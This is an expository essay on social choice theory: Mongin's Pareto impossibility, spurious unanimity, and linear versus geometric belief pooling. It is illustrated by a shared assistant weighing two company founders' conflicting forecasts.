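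When Mongin applied the Pareto principle to these hypothetical preferences too, much of the impossibility returned. Suppose that, in some set of states, each member prefers one outcome to another while everyone else is indifferent between them. The group's relative probabilities for those states must then be those of one member, and under the strong principle all the members must already share them. Other states may carry no such restriction. In Mongin's example, an adventurous holidaymaker and a quiet one want different things in good weather but are both indifferent between all the activities in bad weather. Their disagreement restricts only the group's relative probabilities for different kinds of good weather.

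*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) had already found that two people can reach a Bayesian compromise of this kind only under very restrictive conditions. Mongin thought it was an exaggeration to say that the paradox had gone away, but also wrong to expect it to return in full. The paradox is no weaker for Ana and Ben, whose interests differ in both states.

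### Weaker rules for handling uncertainty

Even if the group doesn't have to maximise expected utility, respect for unanimity can break down when beliefs differ. Working in Savage's framework, Chambers and Hayashi found in 2006 that differing beliefs still make the Pareto principle incompatible with dominance applied event by event. The founders' case shows that the Pareto principle can conflict even with statewise dominance, which is a weaker condition.

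In the first section's example, an assistant could avoid a clash between dominance and the founders' wish to wait by giving Ana a weight of 0.7. A different bet produces a clash even at that weight. Suppose Ana gets 3 units if the industry adopts E, and Ben gets 7 if it does not. Ana values this bet at 2.4 and Ben values it at 5.6, so both prefer it to a sure 2.3 for Ana and 5.5 for Ben. With Ana's weight at 0.7, the bet gives the group 2.1 in either state, while the sure amounts give it 3.26. By statewise dominance, the group should take the sure amounts, even though both founders prefer the bet. We can construct a similar bet for any positive weights. The group's belief and attitude to risk don't affect these comparisons, because each option gives the group the same utility in either state.

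*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) proves a general version. It assumes that the members and the group each have a complete and consistent ranking, respect statewise dominance and follow expected utility for lotteries with known odds. It places almost no other restriction on how they deal with unknown odds, so they may, for instance, use a range of probabilities and be cautious about it. If each member again has some pair of outcomes that only they care about, the group can satisfy the strong Pareto principle only in Harsanyi's case, where everyone maximises expected utility with shared beliefs.

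The two principles together require the group to rank options by a sum, a key idea that Zuber credits to Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin. Each option can be written as a table with a row for each founder and a column for each state. Under the Pareto principle, the group's ranking must depend on how good each row is for that founder. Under statewise dominance, the same ranking must depend on how good each column is for the group. A ranking that meets both requirements must add up separate values for the cells, as expected utility does. Zuber reports that Mongin and Pivato independently reached the same conclusion in a 2015 paper. Their setting is more general and covers problems other than uncertainty, but they need technical assumptions about the set of available options that Zuber avoids.

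### Whether caution helps

In the decision about waiting, risk aversion reduces the range of payoffs for which the assistant overrules the founders, because cautious founders agree to fewer gambles. If both founders are risk-neutral, an assistant that uses equal weights and respects dominance overrules them whenever the split pays each of them between 5 and 8. If both use Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², waiting is worth 6.4 to each, and the range shrinks to between 5 and 6.4.

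For other options, caution makes the conflict worse. Suppose the bet is reversed, so that each founder gets 10 units in the state they think unlikely. Risk-neutral founders value this bet at 2 each, and cautious founders value it at only 0.4. The assistant gets a group utility of 5 from the bet in either state, so it will reject a sure 3 each, which both founders would prefer whether they are risk-neutral or cautious. Sure amounts between 2 and 5 cause a conflict when the founders are risk-neutral, and caution widens that range to between 0.4 and 5.

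Caution can create a conflict even when beliefs are the same. Suppose both founders put the probability of adoption at 0.5. If they are risk-neutral, each values waiting at 5, as the group does, and there is no conflict. If both are cautious, with r(p) = p², each values waiting at 2.5 and would rather have a sure 3. But waiting yields 10 units in total whatever happens, while a sure 3 each yields only 6. The conflict arises even if only Ben is cautious, because both founders would then prefer a sure 5.1 for Ana and 2.6 for Ben, a total of 7.7. Zuber assumes expected utility for known odds, so his theorem does not strictly apply to founders who also use Buchak's rule for coin tosses, but these calculations need only dominance and equal weights.

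The older way of modelling caution, with curved utility functions, doesn't help either. If Ana and Ben have different beliefs but are both risk-neutral and care only about the company's total profit, they have the same utility function, and the assistant can average their probabilities without violating the Pareto principle. If Ben's utility becomes the square root of profit, their utilities differ as well as their beliefs. Mongin's theorem then applies, even though they still want the same thing and their utilities differ only because Ben is now more cautious.

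### An assistant that sometimes has no preference

All these results assume that the group can rank any two options. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, dropped that assumption for the members as well as for the group. In his model a person considers many possible probabilities and finds some more plausible than others. Each probability p has a number c(p), which is 0 for the most plausible beliefs and larger for less plausible ones. The person ranks option f at least as high as option g only if, for every p,

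expected utility of f + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g.

An implausible belief therefore prevents the comparison only if it favours g by a large margin. When no option passes the test, the person has no ranking.

Nakamura assumes, as Zuber does, that each member has some pair of outcomes that only they care about. Under the Pareto principle, the group's utility is again a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If a member has weight α, the group's c(p) must be at least α times that member's c(p). The group must find some belief most plausible, and its c(p) is 0 for that belief. Every member with a positive weight must then also have a c(p) of 0 for that belief. The group can therefore give everyone a positive weight only if some belief is among the most plausible for all of them.

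If Ana finds every probability from 0.5 to 0.9 equally plausible, and Ben every probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the assistant can use 0.5 and give both founders positive weight. They no longer agree to wait, because at 0.5 waiting is worth only 5 to each of them. But if Ana finds 0.51 most plausible and Ben finds 0.49 most plausible, the assistant must still give one of them zero weight, even if each finds the other's value almost as plausible. Allowing for doubt therefore helps when the founders' best guesses overlap, but being open to each other's best guesses is not enough.

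### Giving up the Pareto principle or dominance

No milder change solves Ana and Ben's problem, so their assistant has to either go against the founders' agreements or break one of the basic rules for its own choices. According to Mongin, most writers would keep expected utility for the group and give up the Pareto principle. Economists would then lose a principle that, as Baccelli and Pivato (2020) point out in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, they routinely apply to people's expectations when they assess institutions such as financial markets, where traders often hold different beliefs.

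Mongin warned that the usual argument is incomplete until someone shows that the standards of individual rationality apply to whoever combines the preferences. He thought the case for applying them was strongest for an observer such as the insurer, who is a single decision-maker and as bound by those standards as the experts are. A shared assistant resembles the insurer in this respect.

Keeping the Pareto principle creates a problem over time. Suppose the assistant averages the founders' own expected utilities and decides to wait, and the industry then adopts E. If a split of 6 each is still available, an assistant that went back to equal weights would prefer that split, whichever way the industry had gone. The assistant can stick to its plan only by continuing to count Ana's units four times as heavily as Ben's. Ben agreed to wait, but he may not have agreed to count for less if his forecast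 turned out to be wrong.

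## Does an agreement count if the reasons for it conflict?

The impossibility theorem threatens the ex ante Pareto principle only if the group must maximise expected utility, or at least respect dominance. Mongin also raised an objection to the principle that requires neither assumption, in a paper he wrote in 1997 that stayed unpublished for almost twenty years. He argued that when people agree on an option for conflicting reasons, their agreement gives an outside observer no reason to choose it. He called such agreement spurious unanimity, and Ana and Ben's wish to wait is an example.

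### Mongin's argument from reasons

Mongin claims that an observer who ranks two options for a group needs reasons for ranking one above the other, and that people's preferences alone are not such reasons. A preference may express only a taste, as when someone would rather read than exercise, or it may go against the person's own good, as when a smoker prefers to keep smoking. Such preferences carry no more authority when everyone shares them.

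His remaining premise is that the observer adds nothing of their own. The Pareto principle is supposed to derive the group's judgement from its members' judgements, so the observer may use the members' preferences and their reasons for them, but no outside principle for settling conflicts. The observer's reasons must therefore come from the members' reasons.

In expected utility theory, the reasons for a choice are probabilities and utilities. Ana and Ben both want to wait, Ana because she thinks adoption is likely and would gain from it, and Ben because he thinks it is unlikely and would lose from it. If either is right about the odds, waiting is a bad deal for the other. The observer cannot accept both founders' reasons and has no principle for choosing between them.

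Mongin's example is a poor country, L, whose people are considering a bridge to T, a neighbour that has modernised fast at the expense of its traditions and environment. Some of L's people expect a flood of goods and techniques from T, and hope it will sweep away their backward way of life. The others think L is too small to interest T's businesses. They expect a little more convenience and are glad that life will otherwise stay as it is. An international organisation will build the bridge once L's people agree, and they do. Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

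Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two men who agree to fight a duel, although either could back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal, so he will fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five-sixths, or about 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both want to fight. No shared probability could make both want to fight, because their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues credit a similar example to Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 described experts who all prefer one option even though their average probabilities and average utilities favour another.

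People can also agree on a procedure for conflicting reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want an amendment to pass and others want it to fail, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of the electorate agrees with it, so everyone supports a two-thirds rule. Ana and Ben would be in the same position if they told their assistant to let the staff decide, each sure of winning the vote.

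### What the argument leaves open

None of this shows that the company should split its budget. Mongin states that spurious unanimity does not commit the observer to the opposite preference. Gilboa and colleagues do not argue against the duel itself, only against society using the men's agreement to justify it. To prefer splitting, the assistant needs a further judgement, such as that each founder's well-being deserves equal weight.

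Mongin admits that the argument is less precise than a mathematical theorem. It depends heavily on what counts as a reason. Suppose both founders believe that a company should spend its whole budget on whatever the market rewards, even if they lose out somewhat themselves. They would then share a reason for waiting, and their agreement would be at least partly genuine. Mongin allows for this but replies that within expected utility theory only probabilities and utilities can justify a ranking. An assistant with real principals would have to ask them whether they share such a reason.

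He also applied the argument to cases without any uncertainty, where I find no comparable mistake for the observer to worry about.

In this version, everyone knows that the bridge will end L's traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. Cynics welcome the end of tradition but dislike the convenience, because the poor will demand more say in politics once their lives improve. Sentimentalists welcome the convenience but regret the end of tradition. Each group thinks the good outweighs the bad, so both support the bridge. Mongin again holds that the observer should not simply endorse their agreement.

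This extension is harder to accept, because the cynics and the sentimentalists will both get what they expect, whereas Ana and Ben cannot both be right about the odds. Many ordinary compromises also give each side something the other would rather not concede. Dismissing unanimity about known outcomes would also undermine the ex post criterion, because its supporters use the Pareto principle to rank final outcomes.

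### Agreement about the odds can mislead too

A natural fix is to respect an agreement only when the members share both the probabilities and the ranking of outcomes behind it. This restriction avoids the impossibility theorem, but Mongin found that it fails for a different reason.

Suppose one in ten balls in an urn is white and the rest are black. Ana and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back. They then tell an observer how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Before the draws, the probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Drawing a black ball raises a person's estimate to 0.9, and drawing a white ball lowers it to 0.1, because the number is then even only if the other person also drew a white ball.

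Both founders report a probability of 0.1 that the number is even. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer from these reports that both drew white balls, so the number must be even.

Now suppose the founders choose between a bet that pays each of them if the number is odd and one that pays each of them if it is even. They want the same prize and hold the same probabilities, so under the restricted principle the observer must bet on odd, which is sure to lose. More generally, Mongin showed that an observer who maximises expected utility and respects even these restricted agreements must accept every shared judgement about which of two events is more likely.

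The example works only if the founders have private information and don't hear each other's reports. A shared assistant that keeps each person's conversations private, as SpaceXSI's team bots do, can easily create those conditions. If Ana learns that Ben also said 0.1, she can work out that he drew a white ball, and Ben can do the same. Both are then certain that the number is even, and the observer can safely agree with them.

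Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call a related problem complementary ignorance. Someone draws a card that has a 0.49 probability of being red, 0.49 of being black and 0.02 of being the Joker. Ana and Ben can bet together on either an ordinary card or the Joker, and will share any winnings. Ana privately learns that the card is not black, and Ben that it is not red. Each now gives the Joker a probability of 0.02/0.51, or about 0.04, so both want to bet on an ordinary card. But if they combined their information, they would know that the card is the Joker. Averaging their probabilities doesn't help, because the average is also about 0.04.

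An assistant could miss this even if it knew how the game worked. In the urn case, it can work out the colour of the ball from each founder's answer. Here, a founder would give the Joker a probability of 0.04 whichever colour they had ruled out, so the assistant has to ask about red and black separately. It will then learn that Ana gives black a probability of 0 and Ben gives red a probability of 0.

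*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) offers a partial answer by combining beliefs with a geometric mean. This multiplies the founders' probabilities for each state, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. Red and black both get 0, so the Joker gets 1. But if the founders in the urn case report only on odd and even, the geometric mean of 0.1 and 0.1 is still 0.1. The method also gives every principal a veto, because if one of them wrongly rules out a state, the group's probability for it is 0.

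### What talking can settle

If the founders disagree because they have different private information, a conversation may remove the disagreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, then their current probabilities cannot differ. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. People who tell each other their probabilities, and trust each other, meet this condition.

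To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that Ana's probability of adoption is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2. Ana's private information narrows down the states that their common knowledge leaves open, but whatever she has learned, her probability is 0.8. The probability they started with, averaged over all those states, must therefore also be 0.8. The same reasoning for Ben gives 0.2. Since they started with the same probabilities, the two results contradict each other.

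Under Aumann's conditions, an open discussion would lead the founders to the same probability. No single probability makes both of them want to wait, so they could no longer agree to do so.

People may have to exchange probabilities several times before they agree. Aumann imagines two people who regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One sees it land heads and the other sees it land tails, so they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other has seen only one toss, both move to 1/2 once they exchange these numbers. But someone who has seen three heads and a tail would also say 2/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may give more weight to the tosses they saw themselves, and they may have to exchange revised probabilities before they agree.

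*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such exchanges reach agreement in a finite number of steps if each person's information can take only finitely many forms. The two people may repeat the same conflicting numbers for many rounds before they suddenly agree. In rare cases they settle on a different probability from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. A LessWrong review of the paper illustrates this with two people who each roll a fair die in secret. Whatever they roll, both put the chance that the numbers match at 1/6, so they learn nothing by exchanging probabilities. If they revealed that both had rolled a six, they would know that the numbers match.

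Another example in the review shows why an assistant should also ask where the evidence came from. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Two people each see one of two tosses, and both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Their combined evidence makes this about 99% likely if they saw different tosses, but still only 90% likely if they saw the same one. Two founders who cite the same analyst's report are like two people who saw the same toss, and an assistant that counted the report twice would be too confident.

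Aumann had doubts about the assumption that people start with the same probabilities. Harsanyi had argued that rational people with exactly the same information have no basis for disagreeing. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, which might count against Harsanyi's view or might only mean that they suspect each other of systematic biases. He thought that exchanging probabilities makes sense as an indirect way of sharing information, but that it cannot remove a difference that existed before any information arrived.

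### The case for respecting the agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben have shared everything they know and still hold their original beliefs. In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) describes the ex ante Pareto principle as an ideal of autonomy. He finds it very hard to reject when everyone has the same evidence and the same probabilities, but dubious without those conditions, because people may have false beliefs or much less evidence than the person deciding for them. He grants that a staunch opponent of paternalism would defer to them even then.

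Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, argues for deferring. He imagines two investors who want to trade only because their beliefs differ. Both know this, and they know that no single probability could give both of them an expected gain. The trade harms nobody else. Duffie sees little justification for stopping them. He argues that a person's probabilities are as much a part of their preferences as their tastes, and that there is often no way to test whose are right. A rule against such trades might also stop someone from betting against a market that they correctly think is in a bubble. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, similarly asked why economists readily accept personal utilities but are reluctant to accept personal probabilities.

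One answer is that probabilities can be mistaken about the world in a way that a taste for wine cannot. But Duffie's more technical point is that choices alone cannot distinguish beliefs from tastes. Suppose both founders put the probability of adoption at 0.5, but a unit is worth 1.6 to Ana if the industry adopts the standard and 0.4 if it does not, while the values are reversed for Ben. Ana values waiting at 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 = 8 and splitting at 6, as before, and so does Ben. They would make the same choices as the original founders in every decision. Yet these founders agree about the odds, and waiting now gives them a higher combined value in both states, 16 compared with 12 for splitting. An assistant should therefore check that two principals' beliefs really do conflict before it overrules them for that reason.

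A weaker defence of the original founders is that we don't know whose belief is right. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012) point out that an observer can sometimes judge a bet without taking sides, because the bet lowers the total whoever is right. Waiting is such a bet. The defence is stronger when a bet only moves money from one person to another, or when the comparison of totals is in dispute.

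A consistent rule against such bets is also hard to write. In *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, Crès and Tvede (2018) prove that a regulator that meets three conditions must allow every trade that all the participants want. The first condition is that the regulator allows any trade between people with the same beliefs. The second is that if it allows several such trades separately, it allows them together. The third is that if it allows two unrelated trades together, it allows each of them alone.

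In the paper's example, Ann and Bill want to bet a dollar on the oil price, purely because they disagree about it. Cai shares Ann's beliefs and will be poor if the price is low. Djal shares Bill's beliefs and will be poor if it is high. The regulator would let Ann insure Cai and Bill insure Djal. But the same payments could come from Ann betting against Bill while Cai and Djal insure each other. Having allowed the payments together, the regulator must also allow Ann and Bill's bet when Cai and Djal are absent. This last step can be challenged, because the risks Ann and Bill took were useful only while they protected Cai and Djal. Anyone who wants an assistant to permit insurance and block bets has to reject one of the three conditions, and the one behind this step seems the easiest to give up.

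A deeper difficulty is that the outcomes in the founders' table are not final. Suppose the 6 units each founder expects from splitting depend on whether a rival enters the market. Ana gets 7.5 if it does and Ben gets 7.5 if it does not, and each is 80% sure of being the one who gains. Both still value splitting at 6, but the total is now only 7.5 whatever happens, so the ex post criterion favours waiting. Describing the outcomes of waiting in more detail could reverse the verdict again.

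Hild, Jeffrey and Risse showed in *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (2003) that ex post judgements may keep reversing in this way as the description becomes more detailed. Hild found in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation* that the alternative rules he studied could avoid such reversals only by reducing to ex ante aggregation. Mongin thought an earlier version of this criticism powerful. An assistant that overrules its principals on ex post grounds therefore needs some confidence that it has found the disagreements that matter, including those hidden inside the outcomes.

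### When the assistant can explain the agreement

Mongin's observer collects preferences and reasons and then has to judge. A shared assistant can also go back to Ana and tell her that Ben wants to wait because he thinks adoption is unlikely. She could have worked this out from what Ben stands to gain, but people often don't draw such conclusions when someone agrees with them.

If the founders compare their evidence and settle on the same probability, either they will both choose to split or they will stop agreeing and have an open conflict of interest. The assistant can handle such a conflict with Harsanyi's weighted sum.

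The founders may also keep their original beliefs. Each assigns a probability of 0.8 to the result that would benefit them, which is a reason to suspect overconfidence. Duffie cites a finding that 94% of university professors think they are better at their jobs than their average colleague. The assistant can point out this pattern and ask each founder what evidence would change their mind.

If Ana and Ben still want to wait, their reasons conflict as much as before, so by Mongin's standard the agreement remains spurious. But Mongin distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide. The idea that a unanimous decision by citizens should stand rests on their right to govern themselves, and he thought spurious unanimity probably creates a problem for this idea without calling it into question. Ana and Ben have a similar right to decide how their company spends its money. An informed joint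 instruction to wait therefore has an authority that matching preferences gathered in separate conversations lack.

That authority has limits. The two duellists presumably know that each expects to win, so telling them so would change nothing, and one of them will still die. The founders' choice may also affect employees or investors who never agreed to the gamble, and Duffie's defence of consenting adults explicitly excludes such harm to others.

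Confidentiality can also limit what the assistant tells Ana. If Ben's forecast comes from something he told the assistant in private, the assistant may not be free to repeat it. Even a bare warning that the founders' reasons conflict would reveal to Ana that Ben expects the standard to fail. The assistant could ask Ben for permission to share his forecast, but if he refuses, it has to either break his confidence or let Ana commit the company without knowing why he agreed.

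## When can beliefs and utilities be averaged separately?

If the assistant disregards Ana and Ben's agreement to wait, it still needs a way to rank the options. In 2004, Gilboa and colleagues kept the ex ante Pareto principle only for options whose odds everyone agrees on. They proved that the group must then combine its members' utilities and, separately, their probabilities. If the assistant weights the founders equally, it puts the probability of adoption at 0.5. Waiting is then worth 5 to each founder and splitting is worth 6, so the assistant splits the budget even though both founders want it to wait.

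### Why agreed odds are enough

As in Mongin's theorem, every member and the group maximise expected utility. An event is agreed if all the members give it the same probability, and an option is a lottery if its outcome depends only on agreed events. For Ana and Ben, a bet on a coin toss is a lottery, but waiting is not, because they disagree about how likely adoption is.

Under the restricted Pareto principle, if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Gilboa and colleagues proved that the principle holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probability for every event is a weighted sum of theirs whose weights add up to 1.

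The result about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, since people who face a lottery agree on all the relevant probabilities. The result about beliefs is more surprising, because the principle doesn't apply to bets on events whose probabilities people disagree about. The result still holds because these events can be combined into events whose probabilities people agree on.

Suppose the industry will adopt E this year, next year or never. Ana gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and Ben gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. They disagree about all three outcomes, but they agree about the event that the industry adopts E this year, or that it never does and a fair coin lands heads. Ana's probability for this event is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and Ben's is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Both founders are indifferent between betting on the event and betting against it, so the group must be indifferent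 too. Its probability for "this year" plus half its probability for "never" must therefore be 0.5, which is possible only if it considers adoption equally likely in either year. Any probabilities that meet this condition are a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's. The equal average, for example, is 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

The general proof constructs such events for any disagreement. Suppose Ana and Ben each consider events F and G equally likely, but the group considers G likelier. By Lyapunov's theorem, there is an event whose probability, for each founder and for the group, is halfway between the probability that F happens and the probability that G doesn't. Each founder gives this event a probability of 0.5 and the group gives it less, so the founders are indifferent between betting on it and against it, while the group prefers to bet against it. This violates the restricted principle. The group's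 probability for an event can therefore depend only on the founders' probabilities for it, and further halfway events show that the relation is linear.

### What the weights can be

Gilboa and colleagues place almost no restrictions on the weights. One founder can get all the weight, and some weights can be negative. With weights of −0.25 on Ana's belief and 1.25 on Ben's, the group's probability of adoption would be 0.05, lower than either founder's. Stronger Pareto conditions, like those Harsanyi and Mongin used, rule out negative weights.

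For Ana and Ben, the verdict hardly depends on the choice of weights. If the assistant weights their well-being equally, it splits whatever its beliefs are, as before. If it weights their beliefs equally, waiting is worth 5 regardless of whose well-being counts more, so it still splits. It would wait only if its designer favoured the same founder on both beliefs and well-being. For example, if Ana gets 80% of the weight on well-being and five-sixths of the weight on beliefs, the group's probability of adoption is 0.7 and waiting is worth 6.2.

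Gilboa and colleagues also had a political reason to welcome the result. If nobody could combine conflicting beliefs and tastes, a ruling party might feel excused from representing the minority. The designer of a shared assistant could use the same excuse to obey only one founder.

### Other ways to restrict unanimity

In *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Billot and Qu (2021) count a unanimous preference only if it rests on beliefs that the group can consider reasonable. They prove that this condition, called belief-proof Pareto, holds exactly when beliefs and utilities are averaged separately, with no negative weights.

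Mongin and Pivato describe a related condition by Alon and Gayer, which an assistant could apply in conversation. An agreement counts if every member, using their own probabilities, thinks the option is better for every member. Waiting fails this test because Ana expects it to bring Ben only 2 units. The earlier grant, which pays each founder 10 units if the industry adopts E, passes when the alternative is a sure 1 unit each, because both founders think the grant is worth more than that to each of them. The restricted principle doesn't cover this agreement, since the founders disagree about the probability of adoption. A group that set that probability at 0.05 would turn the grant down.

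In their paper on twofold uncertainty, Mongin and Pivato look for compromises between the ex ante and ex post approaches. They divide each state of the world into a subjective part, such as whether the industry adopts E, and an objective part, such as how a coin lands. They call a source of uncertainty objective if everyone gives it the same probabilities.

Their ex ante compromise preserves every unanimous preference. The assistant adds up the founders' own expected utilities, again without using its own probability of adoption, and waits. If adoption happens, Ana's units count four times as much as Ben's. Mongin and Pivato leave open whether this is fair. They suggest that good forecasters may deserve a reward, since they presumably prepared better, but that bad forecasters may need compensation because they prepared worse. Or perhaps nobody's share should depend on whether their forecast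 was right, since that may be luck.

Mongin and Pivato's ex post compromise respects unanimous preferences only about objective gambles. The assistant uses a weighted sum of the founders' utilities and a single probability of adoption, and with equal weights it splits. That probability need not depend on the founders' beliefs, so the assistant could use 0.3 even if both founders said 0.7. Mongin and Pivato prefer this to requiring an average of the founders' beliefs, which goes wrong when each founder holds half of the evidence. Neither compromise can include any more of the rival approach. For instance, if the ex post version also respected every unanimous preference, all the members would have to share the group's belief.

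Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to using one theorem to settle both a group's beliefs and its utilities. They argue that what the group should believe is a question about evidence, while how it should weigh its members' interests is a question of ethics. They treat how cautious the group should be when the odds are unclear as a third question, about prudence, and leave it for later work.

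To isolate the ethical question, they look for events on which people with very different beliefs almost agree. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about what share of the industry will adopt E. Ana's probability density rises in a straight line from zero at no adoption to its peak at full adoption, and Ben's falls in the same way. Ana is 75% sure that the share will exceed one half, and Ben is 25% sure. If the share is written as a decimal, Ana's probability that the first digit after the decimal point is even is 0.45, and Ben's is 0.55. Their probabilities are 0.495 and 0.505 for the second digit, and 0.4995 and 0.5005 for the third. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea in 1912 to explain why people can reasonably assign the same odds to a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works.

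Pivato and Tchouante's first condition concerns only sequences of bets like these, on later and later digits. If all the members end up firmly preferring one sequence to another, the group must not end up with the opposite preference. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but its beliefs can be anything. A separate condition covers bets for the same two prizes, when everyone ranks those prizes the same way. If the members maximise expected utility, this second condition makes the group's belief an average of theirs but doesn't limit how the group weighs their interests.

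A designer can therefore sum utilities without averaging beliefs. The urn case gives a reason to do so, because the condition on beliefs would make the assistant join the founders' losing bet on an odd number. In another 2022 paper, which Pivato and Tchouante summarise, Pivato counted only agreements that would last as everyone kept learning from new evidence. This approach also leads to summed utilities and puts almost no constraint on the group's belief.

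Bets on late digits also help when founders' values depend on the state. An assistant could not tell the original founders from the pair who both gave adoption a probability of 0.5 but valued a unit at 1.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other. An earlier draft by Pivato and Tchouante (2022) extends the result on utilities to such people. In a bet on a late digit, the 1.6 and the 0.4 average to 1, so the assistant can find the weights before it knows which pair of founders it has, though it must know this before it can compare waiting with splitting.

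These theorems all assume or imply that people follow expected utility when they agree on the odds, so the theorems don't cover a founder who applies Buchak's rule to coin tosses.

### How an average responds to evidence

Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities linear pooling. The equal average of the founders' three-way beliefs was 0.25 for adoption this year, 0.25 for next year and 0.5 for never. The year then ends without adoption. If the assistant updates this average, the probability of adoption in the following year becomes 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. If it asks the founders again instead, Ana's probability is now 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and Ben's is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so their average is 0.39. The two results differ only because the assistant averaged before the news in the first case and after it in the second.

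A trader could exploit this. At the start, a risk-neutral assistant would sell a contract for 3.4 that pays 10 if adoption comes next year and refunds the price if it comes this year. After a year without adoption, it would ask the founders again and then pay 3.8 to buy the contract back. The assistant loses 0.4 if adoption doesn't come this year and breaks even if it does.

The two figures differ because Ben gave the news, a year without adoption, a probability of 0.9, while Ana gave it 0.6. When the assistant updates its own average, it in effect raises Ben's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers Ana's to 0.4, in proportion to those forecasts. When it asks the founders again and averages their answers equally, it ignores the difference between the forecasts. If both founders had thought the news equally likely, the two procedures would have given the same figure. This is consistent with a result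 in *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025), which secures consistent learning by limiting new information to claims on which everybody already agrees.

The assistant could avoid the problem by averaging once and doing all later updating itself. It would then have to choose a date for averaging, and no date is special, because the founders' beliefs on any date already reflect earlier news.

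Linear pooling can also undo a judgement that the founders share. Suppose both think that adoption and a rival's entry are independent. Ana gives each event a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives each 0.2. Ana's probability that both happen is 0.64 and Ben's is 0.04, so the average is 0.34. But the average probability of each event is 0.5, so if they were independent, both would happen with probability 0.25. The assistant therefore treats the rival's entry as evidence for adoption, which neither founder does. One reason to accept this is that if the rival enters, Ana looks like the better forecaster, so the assistant has more reason to trust her about adoption too.

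### Geometric pooling

Geometric pooling extends the geometric mean from the card example to unequal weights by raising each founder's probabilities to the power of that founder's weight. With equal weights, the three-way beliefs give √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2 for each year and √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 for never. After rescaling, these are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the same as before. But after a year without adoption, the assistant now reaches a probability of 0.33 for adoption in the second year, whether it updates its own belief or asks the founders again.

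This works because news that rules out a state leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining states unchanged. Ana thinks adoption next year is twice as likely as never, and Ben thinks it is one-eighth as likely. Their pooled ratio is the geometric mean of 2 and 1/8, which is 1/2 both before and after the news. Geometric pooling also keeps adoption and the rival's entry independent in the example above.

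Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that a group that wants this consistency must combine its members' utilities linearly and their beliefs geometrically. He assumes that the group updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, and that small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump. He applies the Pareto principle only when the members hold the same probabilities for everything. If there is any uncertainty, the theorem needs at least three states. It holds for news that everyone receives and, if every member's belief has some weight, for news that only one member receives. In other work, according to the Paris School of Economics, Dietrich distinguishes six kinds of group updating by the type of information involved, and each allows only certain geometric rules.

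Dietrich chose such a narrow Pareto principle because an agreement about odds can rest on conflicting beliefs. In his example, everyone is confident that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some are confident because they believe government advisers predicted the harm, and they trust the advisers. Others are confident because they believe the advisers denied it and were mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues' principle would apply to this agreement, but Dietrich's doesn't. He conjectures that any rule that meets both his requirements and theirs would have to take its beliefs from a single member.

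The main drawback of geometric pooling is that the result depends on how finely the assistant divides up the possibilities. If it asks only whether the industry will adopt E, the founders' 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.5. Suppose it also asks when. Ana says 0.72 for this year and 0.08 for next, and Ben says 0.02 and 0.18, so their totals are still 0.8 and 0.2. The pooled values before rescaling are 0.12 for this year, 0.12 for next year and 0.4 for no adoption. After rescaling, the probability of adoption is 0.375, lower than before only because the assistant asked about timing. Linear pooling gives 0.5 either way. Gordienko and colleagues show that, when the claims are linked richly enough, only a linear rule can both respect consensus and base the group's probability for each claim solely on the members' probabilities for that claim.

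Dietrich replies that people often revise their own views of old possibilities when they start to think about new ones, so no pooling rule could keep the group's belief fixed. This reply is plausible for founders who had never thought about timing, but it is less helpful if they had and the assistant hadn't asked.

Neither method adds up separate evidence. For the two people who each saw a different toss of the biased coin, both methods give 90%, although the two tosses together support about 99%.

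### Should the better forecaster count for more?

Perhaps Ana sits on the committee drafting the standard and knows far more about its prospects than Ben. If the assistant gives her belief 90% of the weight in a linear average, it puts the probability of adoption at 0.74. It still splits the budget, as long as it weights the founders' well-being equally. If it also gave Ana's well-being 90% of the weight, waiting would be worth about 6.9 and it would wait. Ana would then probably benefit at Ben's expense because she knows more.

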